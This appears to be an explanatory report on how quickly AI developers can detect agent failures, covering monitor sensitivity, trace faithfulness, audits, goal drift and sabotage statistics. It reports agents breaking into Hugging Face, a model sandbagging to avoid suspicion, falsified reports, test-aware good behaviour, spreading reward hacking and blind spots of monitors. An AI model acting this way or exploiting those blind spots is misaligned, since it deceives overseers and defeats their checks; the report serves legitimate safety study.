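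But that limit applies only to alerts. If the monitor's sensitivity, the share of serious failures it catches, is *s*, then serious failures could be 1/*s* times as common as alerts. The upper bound on the rate of serious failures is therefore 3/(*n* × *s*).

| Share of serious failures the monitor catches | Upper bound per ten million sessions | The same rate over a year, at one million sessions a day |
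|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | About 110 |
| 90% | 3.3 | About 120 |
| 50% | 6 | About 220 |
| 10% | 30 | About 1,100 |
| 1% | 300 | About 11,000 |

If a monitor can't detect a certain kind of failure at all, that failure could be common no matter how many sessions pass without an alert. Zero alerts are therefore good evidence that obvious failures are rare, but poor evidence about the failures monitors are worst at recognising.

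The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent and that future sessions will resemble past ones. Neither assumption holds very well. Agents can draw one another into a failure, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, so a failure can be absent from millions of sessions and then appear in hundreds at once. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a clean record with GPT-5.4 is weak evidence of how a more persistent successor will behave.

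On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to its long-running model several weeks earlier. The same day, its responders discovered that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statement may well have been accurate, because it covered one closely watched deployment and the attack came from test runs that OpenAI watched much less. But a reader could easily have taken it to describe the company's agents in general.

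To estimate a monitor's sensitivity, a developer has to test it on known failures. OpenAI describes three ways to do this: running the monitor on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing samples of current internal traffic, and having people or models try to defeat it. A test with 100 planted failures gives a fairly precise estimate. If the monitor catches 90 of them, its true sensitivity to failures of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%.

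Most of the uncertainty is about whether the failures used in tests resemble real ones. Testers can plant only failures they have imagined or already know about. OpenAI acknowledges in its July tests of the long-running model that replaying a real incident is also imperfect, because the agent doesn't always misbehave in the same way the second time and engineers can't perfectly recreate its environment. Audits of random traffic avoid both problems, but if only ten sessions in a million contain a serious failure, an auditor would have to read about 100,000 sessions to expect to find one.

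### When the monitor is the same kind of model as the agent

The monitor OpenAI used in March came from the same family of models as the agents it watched. Critics quickly asked why developers would trust one model to report another when they monitor models because they don't fully trust them. If a model were scheming, a copy of it used as the monitor might not report it.

An OpenAI researcher who works on the system agreed that this is a concern and that the company needs to watch for collusion and measure it. The researcher defended the choice by saying that powerful models currently make the best monitors, and that OpenAI checks each session several times with different monitors, including older models. The researcher added that the misbehaviour found so far comes mostly from an obsession with finishing the current task, or appearing to finish it, rather than from aims beyond that task.

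The reply is convincing for that sort of failure. If an agent cuts corners to finish its own assignment, a separate copy of the model with a different assignment has no particular reason to cover for it. The reply is weaker for the case the critics have in mind. OpenAI's evidence that its models have no longer-term aims comes largely from monitors that read reasoning traces. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's reasoning doesn't always give an accurate picture of its motives. Older models help as monitors because they are less likely to share a new model's aims, but they may fail to follow what it is doing.

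Two models can also make the same mistake without colluding. Anthropic's newer monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because both it and the agent treated the same excuse as plausible. To guard against shared errors, a developer needs some alarms that don't depend on a language model's judgment. Network alerts, identity alerts and decoys provide this for agents that cross a boundary. Probes are the main candidate for detecting an agent that stays within its permissions and misleads its developer, but they too can only detect patterns that resemble their training examples.

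## Whether deception can be recognised within days

A flag from a monitor or probe is only a first signal that an agent has misled its developer. Staff can often check within minutes whether the agent's statement was true, but deciding whether it was deceptive takes longer because that also depends on why the agent made it.

A model deceives someone when it gives them a false impression because doing so serves a goal, such as getting its work accepted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, describes tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI models. Apollo looked for cases in which the model "strategically misrepresents, omits, or conceals" information that users or developers would consider important. An agent can therefore deceive by leaving out an important fact, even if everything it writes is true.

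### Three cases and the evidence for each

An agent may write in its reasoning trace that it intends to mislead someone, or it may misreport its work without writing down any such intention. It may also behave well only when it believes it is being tested. The times below are rough estimates because developers have disclosed the dates of only a few such investigations.

| Case | Evidence at the time | What staff must infer | Realistic time |
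|---|---|---|---|
| States its intent | A written plan and the action that follows | That the plan drove the action, and whom the agent meant to mislead | Hours for one session, weeks for a large group of agents |
| Misreports without stating intent | A false report and a log that contradicts it | Whether the agent knew better, and why it wrote the report anyway | Hours to show that the report is false, days or weeks to investigate intent |
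| Behaves well only under test | Good test results, perhaps with remarks about being in a test | What the agent would do if it believed nobody was testing it | Weeks, if at all |

### When the agent writes down its plan

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a clear example from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos. The model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An analyst who reads that sentence next to the solution could recognise the deception in an afternoon.

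The agents that attacked Hugging Face also wrote openly in their traces, but there were hundreds of agents and their messages were hard to follow. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent organising much of the work.

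Wijk and colleagues also found that the AI analysts helping them read the traces often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. A developer that relies on a model to sort traces in a hurry could miss deception that a person would find obvious.

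Even a clearly stated plan may not show whom the agent meant to mislead. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents planned to falsify their records to fool the automated scorer, and their traces contained no mention of fooling people. Whether that counts as deceiving the developer who runs the scorer is partly a legal question.

### How often traces reveal the real reason

In late 2025, reasoning traces looked like good evidence. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used an AI model to grade the traces of several leading models on difficult problems. The grades measured whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the trace contained everything a person would need to reach the same output. The models scored well on both.

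A reasoning trace can read well and still omit what decided the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed this test, acknowledging the influence of some kinds of hint only 25% of the time. A newer study, *Lie to Me* (2026), reports an overall acknowledgement rate of 69.7% according to one automated judge and 82.6% according to another. This gap shows how hard it is to agree even on whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule more often than hints that applied social pressure, which is mildly good news for incident detection.

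*Lie to Me* also reports that, by a rough keyword count, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers. A customer or regulator who sees only the answer would have no sign of the real reason for it, even though the developer's logs contained that reason.

Short lies may be the hardest to catch in a trace. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites MonitorBench, a benchmark on which monitors did worse when a hint mainly affected the final answer than when another condition shaped the intermediate steps. An agent can falsely write "all tests passed" with hardly any reasoning, so a monitor may have little to read.

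OpenAI now measures this regularly, with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. A model performs a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did. The monitor may have to say whether a hint changed the answer, which steps the model took, or whether it tried to cheat. OpenAI varies whether the monitor can read only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

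g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of clean cases cleared)

A monitor that flags 90% of deceptive cases and clears 90% of clean ones scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no clean cases, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

Monitors that could read the trace did much better than those that saw only actions, and longer traces generally helped. But OpenAI found that, at most trace lengths, Astra's traces revealed less than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. On two of the tests, the gap remained even when the traces were equally long. A planted change had shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that seemed unrelated to it. In separate tests, Astra could sometimes avoid detection when OpenAI told it to.

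These results don't show that Astra deceives people more often. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The monitor reads the traces, however, so less informative traces could explain part of the improvement. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so some of the improvement is probably real.

Other developers report a similar trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October and found that all three had reported growing difficulty in monitoring their models' chains of thought. Google DeepMind, for example, considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though it still finds the model's reasoning traces legible and informative.

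Davies and Bearman distinguish several ways a trace can mislead. The model may settle on an answer and justify it afterwards, or the text may help the computation without describing it. The model may also hide information in its choice of words, although OpenAI has seen no evidence of this in Astra. Each problem needs its own test, and none of the three companies publishes results for all of these tests.

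### Why a false report doesn't prove deception

Suppose an agent reports that all tests passed, but the log shows that it never ran them. The agent may have run a different command and mistaken it for the tests. It may have lost track during a long session and relied on a summary of work it did on an older version. Or it may have known that it had skipped the tests and said they passed to get its work accepted. The report is the same in all three cases, and the log shows only that it is false.

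The agent's own wording may not show whether it was being deceptive either. In one of OpenAI's coding tests, Sol tended to describe forbidden workarounds openly as ways to bypass the rule, while Astra often described similar workarounds as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment. It could equally be motivated reasoning, in which the model convinces itself that what it is doing is acceptable.

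To tell deception from accident, staff can check whether the agent had the correct information when it wrote the report. They can then rerun the session many times, changing one detail, such as whether the agent expects anyone to check its work. If the false reports disappear when it expects a check, they are less likely to have been accidental.

Apollo ran a comparison of this kind on Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In a further 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Apollo found no false labels. Random slips at the original rate would have produced about 34. The explanation might have made the model more careful, but the model also repeated its false claims to a human when answering some follow-up questions, which is harder to explain as carelessness.

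Apollo's testing period lasted three days, so a comparison like this can fit within a short deadline if the test environment is ready. However, it needs many runs. If false labels appear in 17 of every 10,000 runs, an investigator who reran the task 100 times would have an 84% chance of seeing none. The investigator would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Asking the model is quicker but unreliable. In replays of Opus 4.7's intrusion, Anthropic asked the model whether it was authorised to attack the company, and it said yes 75% of the time. When researchers then asked who had granted that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover one. An investigator in a hurry could have recorded either answer as the model's belief.

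Mythos 5 is the hardest case so far. In replays of its intrusion, researchers asked it why it was continuing after it wrote that it might be doing real harm. It withdrew the statement in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

Anthropic points out that some of these answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. Yet the company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Nearly seven weeks after finding the intrusion, Anthropic could argue convincingly that the model's reasoning was biased but could not establish deception.

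No developer could investigate every false report this thoroughly. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, the monitor gave Astra a minor flag on about 7,400 tasks (13.6%). The flags covered many kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI lists overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical low-severity examples. Staff have to choose which cases to pursue, so a deliberate lie that did no visible harm will probably remain recorded as a mistake.

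### When a model behaves well only under test

If a model behaves well because it believes it is being tested, its test results will look good, and it may make no false statement that staff could check.

Apollo found that Astra mentioned being in a test in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 51% at the highest. These figures leave out any cases in which the model suspected a test but didn't write it down. Because Astra noticed so often and there was little time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

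Astra's awareness that it may be in a simulation could also make it behave worse in tests than it would in reality. In AISI's simulated hacking tests, it attacked targets outside its assignment and often considered that the environment might be simulated. AISI could not yet say how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the tests are much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real company.

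OpenAI replays real coding tasks to try to make its tests more realistic. Astra's traces still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. The replays are better than artificial tests, but they still differ from ordinary use in a way that the model sometimes notices.

### A motive that only an experiment can reveal

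During training, an automated grader scores a model's work. The model may learn to do what its developer wants, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the two kinds of model behave identically, so the developer can't tell them apart by watching their ordinary behaviour for longer.

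Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI separated the two by changing what the model believed about its grader. They used an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training.

1. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained one copy of the model on these.
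2. They trained a second copy on documents in which the preferences were the other way round.
3. They gave both copies a task that forced a choice between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to finish the work.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

The researchers' early attempts, which described only one party's wishes, failed because the models assumed everyone else wanted the same thing. A change in behaviour could then have been an attempt to please the user, so the researchers needed the opposing preferences.

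| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 percentage points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 percentage points |

The belief that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the earlier version and by 68 in the later one. The later version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before the researchers added any documents. An ordinary test would have found the broken promises but not how strongly they depended on what the model believed about its grader.

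The reasoning traces showed this behaviour only some of the time. In tests aimed at it, the two versions wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, they took such an action without writing about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic finding that in around 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness that did not appear in its trace.

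The experiment used versions of o3 without safety training, and its results apply only to the kinds of task it covered. Some models recognised that a conflict between the user and the grader was a test, and sided with the user because they thought graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues taught the beliefs through training documents rather than in the prompt, partly to avoid this problem.

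A developer that started such an experiment after discovering an incident could hardly finish it in time for a first report. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of text, which is modest for a large company, but someone first has to suspect the motive, then write and check the documents. The result also describes a model's general tendency and can't prove why it broke a promise in a particular session. Running such experiments before release would be more useful, because investigators would already know what to suspect when something goes wrong.

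### How far audits can find hidden behaviour

In an alignment audit, investigators search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour without knowing what they will find. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) argues that because Astra's traces are less revealing, it is more important to develop audits that go beyond reading them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent can find behaviours that a model hides. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

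The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that examine the target's internal activity helped less.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the target had learned its behaviour from documents describing that behaviour. Its advantage largely disappeared when the target had learned from example conversations and had also received the stronger training against confessing. This is discouraging because audits are most needed for models that are good at concealment.

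A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 could achieve higher rates, but a real audit is harder in other ways. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 later showed. Anthropic's agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four intrusions runs for eight weeks and can be extended, even though METR already knows which sessions to examine.

In AuditBench, a judge was given the planted behaviour and checked whether one of the ten guesses matched it. A developer auditing its own model has no known behaviour to check guesses against, so ten guesses would only give it ten hypotheses to test.

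## Goal drift and subtle sabotage, which may show no single event

Goal drift, an agent's gradual move away from its assigned goal, may not show in any single session. The same is true of subtle sabotage, which is deliberately poor or harmful work that looks like ordinary error. A lie, by contrast, occurs in a particular session that an investigator can read, even if it is hard to prove that the agent lied.

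Suppose a company uses an agent to decide refund requests. In January it refuses 2% of valid claims, and by June it refuses 4%. The agent gives a plausible reason for every refusal, and it has made this kind of mistake from the start. California's reporting form asks for the date of the incident, but the company has no obvious date to give. It could give the day someone noticed the trend, or estimate when the trend began, which could be wrong by weeks.

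### How researchers measure goal drift

Goal drift is hard to catch as it happens because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions", according to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). A check at the end of the task can find it, but by then the agent may have spent most of its effort on the wrong thing.

To measure drift, researchers need a task in which every action clearly counts for or against the assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulated quarter it received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, though none of them told it to switch. The drift score was:

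drift = *b* − *e*

Here *b* and *e* are the shares of its budget that the agent put into stocks that fit its goal, *b* in an undisturbed run and *e* in a run with the pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2. The highest possible score is 1, and the researchers counted negative scores as zero.

The study tested four models from 2024 and averaged the scores over 20 random variations. With plain instructions to maximise profit, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 quarters. When the goal was to cut emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. More forceful instructions to follow only the assigned goal reduced drift a lot.

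In another version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of just 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly kept to its goal even after 64. Most of the drift came from inaction, as agents were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones. A monitor that reads an agent's actions one by one can miss this, because the log doesn't show a sale that never happened. To catch it, someone has to compare the whole portfolio with the goal.

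Arike and colleagues also asked the agents to state their goal at the end, and the answers matched the measured drift fairly well. This check takes little effort, but it seems to work less well on newer models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the simulation on models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. After pursuing a temporary goal, most of the newer models recognised that they should switch back to the original one. In some of the tests they then invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, so they could have stated the right goal while failing to pursue it.

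Under the original pressure from news and emails, the newer models showed almost no drift. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many of them continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. Companies often pass work from a cheap model to a better one, so a developer could find no drift when testing the better model alone and still see drift when that model is in use.

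Unclear instructions caused some of the apparent drift. GPT-5 mini no longer drifted after a handover when its instructions specified that the budget included the stocks it already held. These models are no longer current, and their successors may well do better.

Coding agents can drift from their instructions within a single session. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 tasks in random order and one instruction that applied to all of them. In one experiment, the instruction was to prioritise speed over a security check, but the code contained comments in favour of the check. Over ten runs, GPT-5 mini never broke the instruction on the first task but always broke it by the ninth, so a developer who checked only the first task would have missed the drift.

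The agents in this study mostly drifted towards security and privacy, so they did something safer than their instructions required. A reviewer might not call that a failure, and might even be pleased. The researchers designed the choice to leave a visible mark in the code, so they could count violations with a simple text search, but violations in real work are seldom that easy to find.

Drift can sometimes be traced to a specific event. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to process at once, the software replaces it with a summary, and later summarises that summary too. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a test with 20 project constraints, such as a client's veto of a particular database. On average, 91% of the constraints survived one summary, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. *Governance Decay* (2026) found the same problem with rules of conduct in seven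 model families. Agents that had reliably refused a prohibited action took it once the summary had dropped the rule. A developer can look for this by comparing each summary with the original instructions, and can use the time of the faulty summary as the incident's start time.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A group of agents can go wrong even if each session contains only a minor offence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent violated its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

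The study covered 20,111 agents and six frontier models. In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. The rate was 94% among agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed, and 4% among those who saw only honest work. Rates differed a lot between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

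A monitor that read one of these sessions would find a workaround for one broken test and would probably give it a low severity level. The spread of cheating shows up only when someone tracks the share of agents that cheat over time. Catching individual cheats doesn't necessarily stop the spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record later cheated themselves. A developer could conclude from the reviewer's results that its safeguard was working almost perfectly.

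Small changes by the developer can also shift the rate of cheating. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated with no example to copy. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. A developer that keeps a dated record of changes to its agents' instructions may be able to quickly find the cause of a sudden rise in cheating.

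It is unclear how often this happens outside experiments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The cheating in the networks also stopped when the agents moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule. In a separate experiment, though, the effect lasted into the next problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents exposed to an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

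### How many sessions it takes to notice a changed rate

If no single session is the incident, staff have to notice that failures have become more common. Suppose they review randomly chosen sessions and count the failures. The number they need to review is roughly:

*n* ≈ (*z_a*√(*p0*(1−*p0*)) + *z_b*√(*p1*(1−*p1*)))² / (*p1*−*p0*)²

- *n* is the number of sessions they need to review.
- *p0* is the normal failure rate.
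- *p1* is the higher rate they want to be able to notice.
- *z_a* depends on how often they will accept a false alarm. It is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%, meaning a test that looks only for a rise and has a 5% chance of a false alarm.
- *z_b* depends on how often they want to catch a real rise. It is 0.842 for an 80% chance, which statisticians call 80% power.

The top of the fraction reflects random variation in the count, and the bottom is the square of the change. Halving the change therefore makes the required sample about four times as large.

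Take a failure that normally occurs in 0.1% of sessions and rises to 0.2%:

- First term: 1.645 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0520
- Second term: 0.842 × √(0.002 × 0.998) ≈ 0.0376
- *n* ≈ (0.0520 + 0.0376)² / 0.001² ≈ 8,000

In 8,000 sessions, staff would expect about 8 failures at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at around 13. Reviewing 8,000 sessions takes a team 16 days at 500 a day, or about 19 hours at 10,000 a day.

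Big changes are much easier to spot. Detecting a rise from 11% to 30%, as in Vaid's networks, takes only about 23 randomly chosen sessions. It can be nearly impossible for a human team to detect a small change. A rise from 0.1% to 0.11% takes about 640,000 sessions, or three and a half years of reviewing 500 a day.

These figures assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake. A real monitor catches only a share *s* of the failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless sessions. If the true failure rate is *p*, the rate of flags is:

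*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

The formula gives the required sample size when the old and new values of *q* replace *p0* and *p1*. The table applies it to the same rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

| Failures caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Sessions needed | At 500 a day | At 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 8,000 | 16 days | 19 hours |
| 90% | 0.1% | 16,700 | 33 days | 1.7 days |
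| 90% | 1% | 86,000 | Nearly 6 months | 9 days |
| 50% | 0.1% | 41,000 | 82 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 0.1% | 713,000 | Nearly 4 years | 71 days |

The last row is probably the closest to subtle sabotage, since a monitor will miss most work that looks like honest error. A large developer could still collect 713,000 sessions in a day if its monitor covered every session. Its harder problem is keeping the monitor's error rate steady. If the monitor catches 90% of failures, a rise in wrongly flagged sessions from 0.1% to 0.19% adds exactly as many flags as a doubling of real failures. A new model could cause that rise in wrong flags just by phrasing things differently. People have to read a sample of the flagged sessions to tell whether wrong flags or real failures have increased.

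The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, which is not true when agents copy one another. If staff review sessions in groups of *m* that share a record, and *r* is the correlation between sessions in a group, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With groups of 16 and a correlation of 0.2, the 8,000 sessions become 32,000. Drawing sessions from many unrelated groups avoids most of this increase.

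A developer wants to monitor the rate continuously rather than test it once. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, which aims to detect a change quickly without too many false alarms. A standard method keeps a running score that never falls below zero. In the example with an error-free reviewer, each failure adds 0.69 to the score and each clean session subtracts 0.001. Setting the alarm at a score of 5.5 gives roughly one false alarm per million sessions and detects the doubling after about 12,000 sessions on average. That is 24 days at 500 sessions a day and a little over one day at 10,000.

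Some agents don't run long enough to be caught this way. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a statistical monitor. Over four tasks, the monitor stopped 31 runs, but another 17 ended without being flagged. The paper concludes that over such short periods developers also need to limit what agents can access and check them while they run.

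### Why one flawed piece of work proves little

Capable models make plenty of unintentional mistakes, and a bug planted as sabotage could look just like one of them. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, says that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it had and deleted files by accident.

Suppose an honest model puts a serious bug into 5% of its coding tasks and a saboteur puts one into 10%. Before looking at any work, staff think the odds that their model is a saboteur are 1 to 999. A serious bug is twice as likely from a saboteur, so finding one changes the odds to 2 to 999. Those odds hardly justify starting an investigation, let alone reporting an incident.

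More attempts at the same kind of task give much better evidence. By the formula above, about 150 tasks give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% bug rate from a 5% one. A company could run those in a day if it had a reliable way to grade them. But it would also need to know that an honest model's bug rate is 5%, and this baseline is usually unknown.

One way around this is to give the same tasks to another model. Estimating both rates takes about 340 tasks per model, and the comparison still can't show intent, because the second model may be better at the work. It would be more suspicious if a model did badly only on safety research, or only when success would lead to tighter limits on it, provided the other tasks were equally hard.

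A code audit can show how a flaw works and what damage it could do. Honest error becomes less likely if an auditor finds the same odd flaw in several unrelated projects, or errors that always favour the same result, but a single well-placed bug leaves no such pattern. If an audit doesn't catch the flaw, people may discover it only when the code fails in use or another team can't reproduce a result. This could take months, and an investigator would then need the original session to learn anything about why the model wrote the code that way.

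In one study by Anthropic, a human auditor working with an automated one identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, while the automated auditor alone identified only one. The human found the missing evidence by reading some of the transcripts, which suggests that a company can't speed up this kind of investigation just by running more automated audits. The researchers hadn't trained these models to conceal the sabotage, so a real case could be harder to detect.

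An earlier test described in the *Sabotage Risk Report* gives less reason to expect that intentionally poor work will be detected. An automated auditor detected 7 of 10 models that had been instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was deliberately underperforming on research tasks, which could have been mistaken for a lack of ability.

Nobody has confirmed a real case of subtle sabotage with known dates, so evidence that models would do it comes from simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe frontier models that covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to affect what happened later. These cases show that subtle sabotage can happen, but they don't help much in estimating how often it does.

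### What Anthropic says about its chances of noticing

Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk that its models will sabotage work. The first, summarised in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. The February 2026 report reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.6 and gave much more detail on monitoring.

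That report distinguishes two ways a model could damage safety research. In diffuse sandbagging, the model often does slightly worse work than it could. In targeted sabotage, it tampers with a few important experiments or systems. Anthropic rates monitoring and related safeguards as "weak" protection against sandbagging and "moderate" protection against targeted sabotage.

This may seem the wrong way round, since a model that misbehaves often gives its developer more chances to catch it. Let *c* be the share of harmful actions that the monitor examines, *r* the share of those it flags and *k* the number of harmful actions. If they are independent, the chance of at least one flag is:

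1 − (1 − *c* × *r*)^*k*

Anthropic's main monitor covered at least 10% of the code edits and commands of most staff, and it flagged 91% of 187 synthetic attacks. With *c* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.91, the chance of at least one flag is 9% for one harmful action, 61% for ten, and 95% for 32. These are rough lower estimates, because the monitor also read the earlier actions in each session it sampled. But if the monitor flagged only 1% of the sandbagged work it read, because the rest looked like honest mistakes, the model would have to sandbag about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of at least one flag.

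Staff may also fail to recognise an incident after the monitor flags it. The monitor produced around 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic had not tested how well its follow-up investigations worked, and it warned that they might miss subtle cases "where there isn't a smoking gun". It was also less likely to investigate rare failures that had no clear path to catastrophe.

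Anthropic hoped that a model that regularly sandbagged would mention its intentions often enough for someone to catch it. But a model may not need to plan poor work, in which case its reasoning trace would contain no sign of the sandbagging. The company was also not confident that it could detect sandbagging from unusually bad results, because research areas differ so much in difficulty. It thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to make an experiment take more than four times as long, but a smaller slowdown could easily be mistaken for the effect of a hard problem.

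In the report, Anthropic is more optimistic about detecting targeted sabotage. Researchers often watch the model work on their most important projects, and people review code before it enters the company's shared systems. Anthropic also argues that it needs to catch only a small share of attempts, because one discovery would prompt a search for the others. This is plausible, and the company's search after the Hugging Face breach worked similarly. But such a search helps only after the first discovery, which could come late.

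In both cases, a large part of the argument for low risk is that Opus 4.6 probably has no goal of sabotaging anything. So the "very low" rating doesn't mean that sabotage would probably be noticed if it happened. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in places.

In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models, and said it hoped to extend its internal monitoring to more of its models' work. In August, it raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

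### Realistic times to notice each kind of failure

Failures that cross a clear boundary are much easier to detect than drift or subtle sabotage. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every incident on its list if the companies had applied it, but the list includes only incidents that someone noticed.

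In the table, "measured" times come from real incidents, and "calculated" times come from the formula above. The judgements are rough estimates.

| Failure | Realistic time to notice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary crossing, with live monitoring | Minutes to 3 days | Measured in two cases, at OpenAI in September and AISI in July |
| Boundary crossing, found in old logs | Weeks to 8 months | Measured, but only for incidents that someone eventually found |
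| Deception with a written plan | Hours after a flag, for one session | Judgement |
| False report with no written plan | Hours after a flag to show it is false, days or weeks to investigate intent | Judgement |
| Good behaviour only under test | Weeks, if at all | Judgement |
| Goal drift in one long task | By the end of the task, if someone compares the result with the original goal | Judgement: the simulations measured drift, not how fast staff notice it |
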